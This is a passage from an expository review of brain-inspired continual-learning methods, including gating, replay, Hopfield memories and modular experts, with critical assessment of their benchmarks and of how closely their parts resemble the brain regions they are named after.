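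They also trained networks on five tasks that used the same digit images but shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might count as a "7" in one task and a "0" in another. The protected and unprotected networks both averaged 25.5%, with the unprotected one scoring 98% on the last task and 10% or less on each of the others. This result is weaker evidence about the method than it seems, because nothing in an image showed which labelling applied, and a network that always gives the same answer to the same image can't be right under all five. With random labellings, even the best such network would average about 36%.

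The class-incremental setting is a fairer test because every image has one correct answer. The Split MNIST scores showed that this kind of protection is hardly better than none in that setting. While the network learns 2 and 3, training pushes it towards never answering 0 or 1. Protecting old weights also can't teach the network to tell 1 from 2, whereas replay can, because it trains on old and new digits together. The ablations in *HiCL* fit this explanation, since removing elastic weight consolidation lowered the system's accuracy only when the test named the task.

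### Giving each task part of the network

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) used context-dependent gating, which activates a random subset of units for each task and silences the rest. If each task uses 20% of the units, two tasks share only 4% on average. The idea came from evidence that brains handle different tasks with sparse, mostly separate groups of cells. The method kept accuracy high over long sequences of tasks, particularly when combined with weight protection. Gating reduces the overlap between tasks, and weight protection limits changes to the weights they still share.

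The program needs the task's identity to silence the right units. Tran, Neftci and Wybo (2025), in *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning*, therefore discuss gating as a solution for the task-incremental setting, where that identity is provided at test time.

*Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) replaced the random subsets with learned ones. Its units have artificial dendrites, whose segments respond to particular context signals by strengthening or weakening the unit's activity. This design is based on evidence that segments of real dendrites can do something similar. Only the most active units in a layer then stay on, so the same image can activate different units in different contexts. Training produced different groups of units for different tasks, although some units belonged to more than one group.

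*NISPA* (Gurbuz and Dovrolis, 2022) combines the separate pathways used in gating with freezing connections outright. It cites experiments on dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a dendrite where many connections arrive. When a mouse learns a task, some spines grow and stay enlarged while it learns other tasks. If experimenters remove those spines, the mouse forgets the first task.

NISPA starts with a network in which most possible connections are missing. During each task, it marks the most active units as candidates for protection. It removes connections to these candidates from units that can still change, and adds the same number elsewhere. When the task ends, it freezes the incoming connections of the protected units. These units then receive signals only from other protected units, so nothing learned later can alter their response to an image. New units can still receive signals from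 them, so later tasks can reuse old features.

In tests where the network was given the task's identity, NISPA outperformed the methods Gurbuz and Dovrolis compared it with on four image datasets, using up to ten times fewer trainable weights. They also list the absence of rehearsal as a feature of the brain worth copying, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that the hippocampus replays experiences during rest. Their own class-incremental version had to store and replay a few old examples.

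*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* (2022) used a gating rule based on the prefrontal cortex to reproduce human performance on successive tasks.

### Finding the right part without a task label

McKee and colleagues designed Functional Task Networks to find the right units when nobody names the task. The system has 1,024 units on a square grid. Each is a small eight-layer network that outputs a single number, because a cortical neuron's dendrites may give it as much processing power as a multi-layer network. A mask switches on 128 of the units, and a final layer combines their outputs. The program builds the mask from a batch of labelled examples:

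1. It gives every unit the same mask value, then adjusts these values to reduce the error on the batch, leaving the network's weights alone.
2. It repeatedly averages each value with those of neighbouring units, so that high values form patches on the grid. This imitates the way nearby cortical cells excite one another.
3. It switches on the 128 units with the highest values and switches off the rest, an imitation of inhibition between cells.

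Training then changes only the active units. McKee and colleagues prove that if two tasks use entirely separate units, learning the second can't affect the first. The mask multiplies an inactive unit's output by zero, so the unit's weights don't affect the error, and training to reduce the error doesn't change them. The guarantee holds only if the software also switches off other sources of change, such as a rule that gradually shrinks all weights.

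At test time, the program builds a new mask the same way from another labelled batch, without being given the task's identity. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks. The fast version averages over large neighbourhoods twice, and the slow version averages over small ones 15 times.

| Method | Three synthetic tasks | Shuffled labels | Scrambled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.0% | 25.5% | 82.9% |
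| Elastic weight consolidation | 67.0% | 25.5% | 94.1% |
| Mask without averaging | 52.8% | 95.1% | 92.6% |
| Fast version | 89.1% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Slow version | 83.3% | 97.6% | 95.9% |

The comparison on shuffled labels favours the masking methods, because they use the labelled batch to identify which labelling applies, while the two networks without masks don't get this information. A better comparison would keep a separate small network for each task, try them all on the labelled batch and use the one that made the fewest errors. This simple system also can't forget, but McKee and colleagues didn't test it. They acknowledge that their baselines are minimal.

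The cortical grid matters less than the masks. On both digit tests, masks without averaging between neighbours came within about three points of the slow version. Averaging made a large difference only on the synthetic tasks, where masks without it lost 7 points because tasks overlapped and another 35 because the program failed to find the right units again. But the program took only one step to adjust the mask values on those tasks, compared with 10 to 20 on the digit tests. More steps might have provided much of the benefit of averaging.

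The network also has room for only eight tasks with separate units, because each task uses an eighth of the grid. The ten scrambled-pixel tasks had to share some units, so the guarantee could not cover them all. Average forgetting on those tasks was 1.9 points, compared with 0.4 points on the five shuffled-label tasks.

*Functional Task Networks* describes a later version that applies the same masks to a pool of small adapters in a language model. The model learned six ways of rewriting text in sequence. The masks reduced forgetting from 7.37 to 0.07 nats, a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms. If these are averages per token, the probability the model gave to the right token on old tasks fell by a factor of about 1,600 without the masks and by about 7% with them. This version also needs a small labelled batch at test time. A chatbot user could supply one by giving a few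 examples of the desired style, but a camera used to identify animals has no such examples.

### Turning adjustments into lasting weights

Tran and colleagues' system does not need to choose which part of the network to use at test time. It builds on the observation that many cortical neurons receive sensory signals near the cell body and signals from higher brain areas on more distant dendrites. Ordinary weights represent the sensory connections. The signals from higher areas are represented by "modulations", sets of numbers that scale and shift the activity of the network's units.

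For each new class of images, the program first freezes the weights and trains a modulation on a few labelled examples. This modulation gives images of the new class similar codes, at right angles to the codes of other classes. The program then freezes the modulation and trains the weights on unlabelled images, so that the network's unmodulated code for an image moves towards its codes under the modulations learned so far. These include the modulations for old classes, which keep the weights near solutions that worked for those classes. Tran and colleagues describe this as replaying how the network solved a task instead of replaying the images.

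They trained the system on CIFAR-100 in five sessions of 20 classes, with labels for only 1% of the images. A linear classifier that used the network's codes to tell all 100 classes apart then scored 60.7%. The score was 59.3% with the same self-supervised training but no modulations, and 41.6% for a network trained only on the labelled images. Most of the advantage over the labels-only network therefore came from learning from unlabelled images, which doesn't require any ideas taken from dendrites.

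The ablations, which used all the labels, also show that training the modulations accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, random modulations raised accuracy by 0.4 points, fixed but untrained ones by 0.8 and trained ones by 1.4, so slightly disturbing the network during training evidently helps on its own. Training the modulations mattered more on ImageNet-100, where trained modulations raised accuracy by 3.8 points and random ones by 1.2.

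These scores measure whether the codes still contain the information needed to separate the classes, not whether the network could name the classes by itself, so they aren't directly comparable with the class-incremental scores of systems like HiCL. The method also has to store the modulations, which take about 4.1 million numbers for 100 classes. That is less than half the size of a second copy of the network, which some rival methods keep, but memory use grows with each new class.

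### A thalamus for a language model

The most elaborate recent design has parts named after three brain structures. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) describes TRC², a language model built from a stack of "cortical columns". Each column contains an attention layer and a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to two of eight small networks.

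The "thalamic router" sits between columns. It compresses a column's output, combines it with an average over earlier tokens, and lets strong signals in the result suppress others. It then adds the resulting signals to the queries of the next column's attention layer, which affects what that column retrieves from earlier text. Every token passes through all the columns, so the router doesn't choose which ones run, despite its name.

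The "hippocampal" part stores surprising internal states from the model and feeds the closest matches back into later columns. It also performs ordinary experience replay by keeping old passages of text and mixing them into training, with more replay when the model's predictions on earlier material get worse.

Khadangi trained the model on web pages, then Wikipedia articles, then school mathematics problems. He measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table shows the effect of removing each part from a version with 226 million weights. The last column gives the average rise in the logarithm of perplexity on web text up to the end of the Wikipedia stage.

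| Version | Final perplexity: web | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Forgetting of web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 990 | 69 | 31 | 0.63 |
| Without thalamic router | 1,285 | 55 | 31 | 0.86 |
| Without hippocampal part | 2,016 | 613 | 27 | 1.19 |
| Without either | 2,050 | 550 | 27 | 1.23 |

An ordinary transformer of about the same size also scored 1.23 on forgetting at that point, so the two added parts seem to account for all of the improvement. The hippocampal part matters more. The thalamic router, which has only about 0.1% of the model's weights, helps when the hippocampal part is present but hardly at all without it. However, removing the router improved the final score on Wikipedia.

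Khadangi removed the hippocampal part as a whole, so the results don't separate the effect of storing surprising states from the effect of replaying old text. Replay may be responsible for most of the effect, since plain replay helps so much in other systems. The comparison doesn't include a transformer with the same replay buffer, which would have tested this.

Even the complete model forgot a great deal. Its perplexity on web text rose 26-fold, from 38 after the web stage to 990 at the end. The comparison with other models is also harder to interpret after the mathematics stage. On the mathematics problems they had just trained on, the transformer had a perplexity of about 2,800 and TRC² had 31, yet they predicted similar shares of tokens correctly, 53% and 57%. The transformer had probably gone over a small dataset so often that it became very confident in its wrong answers. This overconfidence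 would also raise its perplexity on the older texts, which would look like extra forgetting.

### Does modularity itself reduce forgetting?

All these designers decided in advance how to divide up or protect the network. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) let a division evolve instead. They simulated the evolution of small networks that had to learn which foods to eat as the seasons changed. In some runs, they penalized networks for each connection. Those networks evolved more modular wiring, learned new skills faster and retained more of the old ones.

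This supports the idea that structural modularity helps, but the connection penalty also left the networks with fewer connections, which by itself makes two skills less likely to use the same connection. The networks could also learn at different rates in different connections. Ellefsen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a separate module for learning from reward, which let the networks switch learning on only when there was something to learn. Separate wiring may help little unless something also controls where learning happens.

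In *Dynamically Modular and Sparse General Continual Learning* (2023), Varma, Arani and Zonooz argue that tasks still interfere with each other when a network replays a buffer of old examples, because every weight responds to every task. Their system, Dynamos, keeps the buffer but learns to activate only some of the network's units for each image. They report that these subsets of units are specialised yet reusable, and overlap more for similar images.

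Such overlap is a sensible compromise, because completely separate subsets can't share what they have learned. But a unit that is active mainly for pictures of dogs may also help the network classify other images. To show that a subset is functionally specialised, researchers would have to switch it off and find that accuracy falls much more on the images it normally responds to than on others.

### Overlapping memories on separate dendrites

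A brain may be able to keep memories apart without storing them in separate cells or regions. Sebastian Onasch and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Neuron* in 2026. They simulated neurons with several dendritic branches, as the Munich research cluster SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) explains. In their model, inhibitory signals that vary with context determine which branches can change their connections, while the other branches retain earlier learning.

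A neuron can then join one group of cells through one branch and a different group through another. In the simulation, these overlapping groups formed without erasing earlier connections, and the model could recall a whole pattern from part of it. The model also linked groups across several simulated brain areas. In one test, it used sounds to separate images too alike to tell apart by sight.

The mechanism resembles both families of artificial methods. It protects particular connections, as elastic weight consolidation does, but the context selects them before learning starts, whereas elastic weight consolidation estimates their importance afterwards. It also depends on a signal that differs between contexts, as gating does, but it can restrict learning to one branch while the rest of the neuron still takes part in other memories.

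Other work makes the proposal plausible. *The dendritic engram* reviews earlier models in which sending different inputs to separate dendrites prevented catastrophic interference. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports a study in which activity in dendrites could differ from activity in the cell body. Neuroscience News describes a mouse study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which about one in four memory cells in the hippocampus acted as a shared hub. This suggests that the brain can reuse cells across memories without mixing those memories up.

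The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that the idea that inhibition on single branches protects memories still needs experimental confirmation. Experimenters could block this inhibition in an animal while it learns a second task. If the model is right, the animal should forget more of the first task.

If the model is right, engineers don't need separate regions to avoid interference, and a neuron's location would reveal little about which memories it holds. Disabling a whole neuron would disturb every memory it takes part in, so researchers would have to disable single branches to see what each contributes.

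## Whether the parts of these learners behave like the brain regions they are named after

Researchers can't tell from a network's accuracy whether a part labelled "hippocampus" functions like a hippocampus, so some measure activity inside the network. These measurements are most informative when they could have shown that the label was wrong.

### An autoencoder and a Hopfield network

Jun and colleagues built a model with parts named after the neocortex and the hippocampus, predicted what each part would do, and then measured what it did. They took the arrangement of the parts from a 2024 model by Spens and Burgess.

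The "neocortex" is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, here 48 numbers, and its decoder redraws the image from the code. Training reduces the sum

(error in the redrawn pixels) + (penalty for codes that stray from a standard bell curve)

The encoder adds randomness to each code, and the penalty packs the codes of all images around the same centre. Neighbouring codes therefore have to produce similar images.

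The "hippocampus" is a modern Hopfield network, which returns a weighted blend of its stored patterns when given a cue. After the model learned the first pair of digits in Split MNIST, the Hopfield network stored the codes of about 600 (5%) of the images. To replay old digits, the program cues the Hopfield network with random noise. The network settles on a memory, and the decoder turns that memory into an image. The autoencoder then trains on equal numbers of replayed and new images. Much higher or lower proportions of replay worked less well.

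The model scored 89.7%, compared with 67.8% for the same autoencoder without replay and 95.6% for one trained on all the digits together. It redraws test images, and the score depends on whether a separate classifier, already trained on all ten digits, labels each drawing correctly. These figures aren't comparable with other Split MNIST scores, because the model itself doesn't classify digits. An autoencoder can often redraw a digit it has forgotten or never seen, because digits share strokes. That may be why the version without replay scored 67.8%, while a classifier with no protection against forgetting scores about 20%.

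Jun and colleagues then tested the division of labour. To test pattern separation, they measured the average distance between the codes for 128 new images of each digit, first in the autoencoder and then after the Hopfield network had replaced each code with a memory. The average distance was larger in the Hopfield network for all ten digits.

To test pattern completion, Jun and colleagues covered the centre of each test image with a black square of 10 by 10 pixels. The decoder then redrew the image either directly from the autoencoder's code or from the memory that this code retrieved. For every digit, the image drawn directly from the code was closer to the original. They concluded that the autoencoder completes patterns and the Hopfield network separates them.

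### What the design decided in advance

The distance between the Hopfield network's outputs depends on β, which sets how strongly the best match dominates the blend. Suppose the network stores two memories, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two images of a 3 have the codes (1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1), which are 0.14 apart. With a very large β, the first retrieves (2, 0) and the second retrieves (0, 2), so the distance grows to 2.83. With the same β, the codes (1.9, 0.4) and (1.5, 0.2), which are 0.45 apart, both retrieve (2, 0), so the distance shrinks to zero. With β close to zero, every code retrieves the average, (1, 1), and all differences vanish.

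Jun and colleagues chose a large β so that the network would recall individual memories, which ruled out the last of these outcomes. The other two remained possible, so the larger distances are informative about the model. They don't establish pattern separation, though, because the average distance would also rise if some 3s retrieved memories of 8s. A stricter test would take pairs of very similar images and check that their codes moved apart while each still retrieved the right digit. The name "Hopfield network" also adds little here, because with β this large the network behaves much like a program that searches a list of stored codes for the best match, which should give about the same distances.

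The completion test favoured the autoencoder because the test images were new. The Hopfield network had not stored their codes, so it could only return the code of some other image. It could have done better than the autoencoder only if the black square distorted the autoencoder's output so badly that a different 3 looked more like the original. A fairer test would cover part of an image whose code the network had stored. In complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, the hippocampus recalls a particular experience from a fragment in this way, and the Hopfield network might well do better on such a test.

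These results therefore confirm that the two parts work as designed, but they give little reason to think that the brain-region labels would predict anything the design doesn't already imply. The separate clusters in *HiCL* give little reason either, because the training objective had pushed them apart.

### Fast and slow layers that nobody assigned

Zhou and Schapiro (2024), in *Emergence of complementary learning systems through meta-learning*, let a division of labour emerge within networks. Each layer had an adjustable learning rate and level of competition between its units. To apply the competition, the program multiplies the activity of the layer's kth most active unit by a number specific to that layer, then subtracts the result from every unit's activity. A larger multiplier silences more units and makes the layer's code sparser.

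The networks learned to classify handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Training had two levels. At the inner level, the network made a trial update to its weights using a batch from the current task. At the outer level, the program tested the updated network on a mixture of current and earlier data, and used the error to adjust the starting weights and each layer's settings. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network also learns how to learn.

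When networks with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned their own settings, the top layer developed the sparsest code and a much higher learning rate than the earlier layers. Networks with fixed settings didn't show this pattern. With two hidden layers, networks that learned their settings also performed better than those with fixed settings and used fewer active units, although the training objective didn't reward sparsity.

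This is stronger evidence for the theory than a built-in division would be, because the top layer could have ended up slow and dense, or all the layers could have ended up alike. Instead, the layers formed a gradient like the brain's, where signals pass through the sensory areas of the neocortex and converge on the fast, sparse hippocampus. In a longer study, *A gradient of complementary learning systems emerges through meta-learning* (2025), Zhou and Schapiro report that learning rates in the early layers peaked early and settled, while the higher layers stayed plastic. They compare this with brain development.

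Zhou and Schapiro also gave one network two parallel top layers, one four times as large as the other, to represent two pathways within the hippocampus. The network had to name each image's category and identify the individual image. The larger layer became sparser and learned faster, and disabling it made the network much worse at identifying individual images. The larger hippocampal pathway has the same properties. Zhou and Schapiro did not build in the differences in speed and sparsity, which followed from the difference in size.

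The networks match only part of the theory. Nothing in them stores an episode, completes it from a fragment or replays it to the slower layers. Instead, the outer level of training supplied earlier data. The top layer's speed might also be due more to its position next to the output than to anything specific to a hippocampus.

### Context units that come to stand for tasks

*Thalamus* (Hummos, 2022) describes an algorithm in which a network detects, without being told, that its task has changed. The name comes from experiments suggesting that part of the thalamus tracks the current task and helps the prefrontal cortex switch between tasks.

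The main network stands for the prefrontal cortex, and a short list of context values, z, stands for the thalamus. Each context value amplifies the activity of a random subset of the network's units. At first, the program trains the weights as usual. If accuracy suddenly drops more than 0.1 below its running average, the program freezes the weights and adjusts only z to reduce the error. If accuracy recovers, the network had probably already learned the task and only the context had to change. If not, the program resumes training the weights.

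Hummos tested this on a stream of five tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals, without telling the network which task it was facing. The network soon handled most switches between tasks by changing z alone. It averaged 3.6 weight updates and 96% accuracy, compared with 23.7 updates and 91% for an ordinary network, although counting changes to z brought its average to 272 updates. In another test, the network learned four pairs of handwritten digits and then met a fifth with its weights frozen. After adjusting z on one labelled batch, it classified the new pair with 91% accuracy. Since only z could change, z must have selected the right behaviour.

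The task is harder to identify from the context values. When Hummos first trained a network with task labels and then let it search for contexts, similar tasks ended up with similar context values. Without labels, the values for a task drifted over time, so a classifier trained to identify tasks from them could go out of date. Some tasks had two clusters of context values and shared one of them with another task. *Thalamus* describes this distribution in its appendix as "somewhat difficult to interpret", although its full title includes the phrase "disentangled representations".

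The algorithm's version of the thalamus also resembles the real one less than its name implies. In *A Decade of Thalamus*, Halassa (2025) describes the thalamus as compressing the cortex's activity into a few context signals. The algorithm's context is small because its designer limited z to 10 or 15 numbers, and the program calculates their values from the network's errors. Hummos proposes that a second network could learn to calculate these values, as connections from the cortex to the thalamus might, and leaves comparison with brain recordings to future work.

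Gates don't automatically come to represent tasks. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied the conditions in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are two sets of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are their gates. Two tasks alternate, and the network never learns which is current. Sandbrink and colleagues made the gates change faster than the weights and discouraged negative or very large values, because real neurons respond quickly and have limited, non-negative firing rates.

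At first, both sets of weights changed whenever the task switched. Gradually, each set came to match one task, and the network switched tasks by changing its gates instead. Training changes each set of weights in proportion to its gate, so a nearly closed gate protects its weights from being overwritten. The more specialised the weights become, the faster the gates can switch to the right set. When Sandbrink and colleagues removed the constraints on the gates, both sets of weights kept adapting to the current task and overwriting what they had learned from the last one. A diagram of the network's parts therefore doesn't show whether its gates represent tasks.

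### Separating what to do from how to do it

A context signal is easier to read if its designers define what it can mean. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, split their learner into two systems. The "what" system divides each task into stages, such as looking at a stimulus, remembering it and responding. The "how" system is a network with a separate set of weights for each stage. At each moment it uses the blend

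W = Σ p(z) W_z

where p(z) is the what system's estimate of the probability that the task is in stage z. If the estimate is 90% for "stimulus" and 10% for "response", the network uses 90% of one set of weights and 10% of the other.

The learner trained on six tasks in sequence, including one that required pointing towards a remembered stimulus and another that required pointing away from it. It kept its performance on all six, while elastic weight consolidation did not prevent severe forgetting. Another method kept changes for different tasks in separate directions, but later tasks became harder to learn as fewer directions remained. One comparison method also used a second network to control the weights of the first, but trained both together on the tasks. It forgot quickly, so adding a controller was not enough to prevent forgetting.

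The stages also helped with new tasks. After learning three tasks, the learner reached about 83% accuracy on a fourth within 40 trials by putting stages it already knew into a new order, with the how system frozen. Three rival methods scored between 53% and 64% after 512 trials, even though they could retrain the whole network.

The experimenters designed the tasks, so a researcher can check the inferred stages against the true ones. The "what" system got most of them right, but it merged waiting at the start of a trial with holding a stimulus in memory, because both stages have the same inputs and the same required output. This error shows a limit on what the stage labels mean, since the system has no way to distinguish two stages that a person would consider different jobs.

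Shan and colleagues mention several candidate brain areas for their systems but don't assign the systems to any of them. Their model is easier to interpret than *Thalamus* because its designers defined a set of stages for the context signal to represent, not because of any brain label. The learner is also told the task's name in both training and testing, so it doesn't have to work out which task it faces, which is the problem Hummos set out to solve.

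### Comparing distances instead of units

To test whether a network and a brain share a code, researchers have to compare them even though the network's units don't correspond one to one with voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Most methods that predict brain activity from language models fit a mapping from units to voxels. Representational similarity analysis doesn't need one, because it compares the distances between activity patterns in the network with the corresponding distances in the brain.

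Suppose a volunteer in a scanner judges trees by their leafiness. Tree A has many leaves and many branches, tree B has many leaves and few branches, and tree C has few leaves and many branches. Two voxels respond to A with the values (5, 1), to B with (5, 2) and to C with (1, 1). The table gives the distance between each pair of responses and the distances that two theories predict.

| Pair | Measured | Theory 1: the brain encodes both features | Theory 2: it encodes leafiness only |
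|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A and C | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 4.12 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The measured distances correlate at 0.53 with the first theory and above 0.99 with the second. Researchers can calculate a network's distances in the same way and see which theory they fit. Real studies use many more items because three distances could fit a wrong theory by chance.

The method also discards information. If the two voxels swapped values, every distance would stay the same. A match therefore shows that two systems arrange items alike, but not which units carry the information or how they compute it.

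### Separate axes for separate tasks

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) used this method in their brain-scanning study of trees and gardens, *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. In the study, 32 volunteers learned from rewards and penalties which trees to plant in each garden. Their average accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% in the scanner.

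Flesch and colleagues compared the scans with seven theories, four of which appear in the table. The "grid" and "right angles" theories are the two codes that networks had developed on this task. The grid code keeps both features, while the right-angles code keeps mainly the feature that is relevant in each garden and puts the two gardens' relevant features on perpendicular axes. In the "parallel" theory, these axes line up, so trees worth planting get similar codes in both gardens. In the last theory, the brain encodes only branchiness. The numbers are t-values, the average fit across volunteers divided by its standard error.

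| Theory | Early visual cortex | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Posterior parietal cortex | Mid-cingulate cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Right angles | 1.8 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Parallel | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Branchiness | 4.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The right-angled code fits all three frontal and parietal regions far better than the alternatives do, but it doesn't fit early visual cortex well. Networks learn the task up to ten times faster with the grid, but the right-angled code withstands noise better. Volunteers whose scans fitted the right-angled code more closely also kept the two rules apart better in their choices. These correlations were moderate (0.27 to 0.38) and don't show that the code caused the better choices.

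Flesch and colleagues tested causation directly in the networks that developed the right-angled code by disabling hidden units. About 60% of the hidden units responded in only one of the two tasks. Disabling these lowered accuracy to about 70%, while disabling units whose responses did not depend on the task did not lower it. No one ran a comparable test on the volunteers, so the evidence that people and networks share a code is stronger than the evidence that they share a mechanism.

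The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Flesch and colleagues reanalysed recordings from two macaques that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The right-angled theory fitted one animal best, and a code for colour alone fitted the other. Flesch and colleagues later corrected the paper because they had switched the labels for colour and motion. The scientists who made the recordings had originally concluded that the monkeys' cells largely kept the irrelevant feature. The two groups published a joint note, *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), in which they judged a different explanation of the monkey results more likely. They didn't dispute the human scans.

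The networks in this comparison weren't continual learners. Flesch (2022) acknowledges in *Representation Learning for Continual Task Performance* that the simulations avoided forgetting by mixing the two tasks. The scans therefore support a theory of how brains keep tasks apart, but they don't show how a brain could develop this code by learning one task after the other.

### A network that learns its own gates

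Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) proposed an answer in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*. They started from the observation that people do better on the tree task after learning one garden at a time than after switching between gardens at random, whereas ordinary networks do better after random switching.

Their network has two task units, one for each task, connected to 100 hidden units. After each ordinary training step, it applies a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Written relative to their average, the signals from the task units are (0.5, −0.5) during the first task and (−0.5, 0.5) during the second. Suppose the connections from the task units to one hidden unit start with weights of 0.1 and 0. In the first task, the input to the hidden unit is

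0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

The rule multiplies this by each task signal, which gives changes proportional to +0.025 and −0.025. In the second task, the input is −0.05 and the signals have the opposite signs, so the changes are the same. One weight therefore grows positive and the other negative, whichever task comes first. The full rule also includes a term that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The hidden unit then switches on for one task and off for the other. Other hidden units start with a slight preference for the second task and develop the reverse pattern.

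With this rule, the network learned the second task without losing the first, and its code took the same right-angled form as in the scans. The rule didn't specify that form directly or assign units to tasks. But Flesch and colleagues chose the rule because it gives the connections opposite signs, and they already knew that this leads to right-angled codes. The match therefore shows only that such a mechanism is sufficient.

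To explain why people do worse with mixed practice, Flesch and colleagues made the task units "sluggish". Each unit passes on a running average of recent task signals, so signals from different tasks mix when the tasks switch often. The network then tends to learn a single compromise rule, which works for trees that have the same correct answer in both gardens but fails on many of the others. People made the same kind of error after mixed practice. With both additions, the network reproduced the main differences between volunteers who learned the tasks in blocks and those who switched between them at random.

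The method is fragile. The network forgot more of the first task as the blocks got longer, and the two learning rules needed careful balancing. The Hebbian rule also picks up whatever varies most in the input. That happened to be the task signal with simple images but not with pictures of trees, so Flesch and colleagues had to restrict the rule to the connections from the task units. They tested only two tasks and always gave the network a signal identifying the current one.

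The model makes a prediction that its designers hadn't already seen in a brain. After mixed practice, the network's code arranged the trees mainly along a diagonal instead of on right-angled axes. The diagonal ran from trees that should be rejected in both gardens to trees that should be planted in both. Researchers could scan volunteers after mixed practice and look for that diagonal in the prefrontal cortex.

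## Networks built or trained to have brain-like regions

Flesch and colleagues' networks learned to represent two tasks along separate axes, though no one had assigned units to either task. Other researchers divide a network into regions themselves, then check whether each region does an identifiable job. Dividing the wiring doesn't always lead the regions to take on different jobs.

### Separate wiring without separate jobs

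Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied whether wiring determines how modules specialise, using a network small enough to control precisely. It has two densely connected modules with a limited number of connections between them. Each module receives its own image of a digit, and the right answer depends on both digits, so the modules have to communicate. If wiring alone determined specialisation, each module would specialise in the digit it receives.

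The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected if the wiring ignored the modules. Suppose two equal modules have every possible connection inside them and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Then

Q = 1 / (1 + p) − 1/2

With no connections between the modules, Q reaches its maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.35, 85% of all connections lie inside a module, and most people would call the network modular. Yet the 2021 version of the study found that networks this modular could show little or no specialisation. Only extreme levels of structural modularity guaranteed it. This may be because the modules can still exchange a lot of information about either digit. At Q = 0.35, p is about 0.18, so two modules of 100 units each would have almost 1,800 connections running in each direction.

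Researchers don't agree on how to define specialisation, so the study measured it in three ways. The first freezes the network and trains a new output layer on a single module's activity. If the module is specialised, this layer can identify the digit that the module receives but not the other digit. The second searches for the connections that are sufficient to identify one digit and counts how many lie in the module that receives it. The third compares a module's activity for pairs of inputs that share one digit. A specialised module responds similarly when its own digit stays the same, but not when only the other digit does. The three measures gave broadly similar results, so the lack of specialisation didn't depend on a single definition.

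Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. If the same two digits always appeared together, for example, a module that encoded one would also encode the other, and nobody could say which it specialised in. Specialisation was also more likely when the network had very limited resources, because a network with units to spare can process both digits in both modules.

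Specialisation also varied over time, depending on when the modules exchanged information and how much they could send. A module might encode only its own digit at first and both digits a few steps later. Disabling it for the whole trial would hide this change. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* similarly shows mathematically, for modules simple enough to analyse, that designing a network with modules does not guarantee that they specialise.

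### Routes that form only under pressure

Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, gave their modules different sizes and looked for regular routes through them. Each of the network's three layers contains a recurrent network of 16 units, another of 32 units, and a skip connection that passes the signal on unchanged. A router in each layer sets how much each of the three "experts" contributes at each moment. The network learned 82 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists use, with different rules, inputs and delays.

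To compare routes, Cook and colleagues calculated the complexity of each task's route:

complexity = average over time of Σ wⱼ sⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the share of the output that comes from expert j, and sⱼ is its number of units (zero for a skip connection). If one layer's router gives 50% to the skip connection, 30% to the small expert and 20% to the large one, that layer adds 0.3 × 256 + 0.2 × 1,024, or about 282.

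Cook and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starting points. If hard tasks naturally went to large experts, the 82 complexity scores would be similar from one network to the next. The average correlation between networks was only 0.03. Adding the complexity to the training loss, which penalizes the use of large experts, raised it to 0.15. Dividing this penalty by the network's error on the task raised it to 0.71. The division keeps the penalty small while the network is still bad at a task and makes it large once the network has mastered it.

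A consistent route can still depend on experts outside it. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert that contributed less than 2.5% of a layer's output, average accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 16%. A diagram of only the main contributors would therefore have left out experts the network needed.

Their remedy was to switch off minor contributors at random during training, with probability

0.8 − 8w

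for an expert that contributes a share w below 10%. An expert that contributes 2.5% is off 60% of the time, so the network learns not to depend on it. Networks trained this way kept an accuracy of roughly 75% after the same kind of removal. They started from only about 86%, though, so their error rate before any removal was nearly eight times that of the original networks. Cook and colleagues call the effect on performance relatively minor, but it is a substantial price for routes that people can trust. The correlation between networks also fell, to 0.51.

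Cook and colleagues report that the resulting routes match how the brain uses its cortical and subcortical systems to learn and solve tasks of varying difficulty. However, the complexity score measures how much computation a task receives, not what each expert computes. Two networks could have identical scores and still use their large experts for different steps. The study also doesn't test forgetting, because the networks were trained on all 82 tasks mixed together.

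### Four experts named after brain networks

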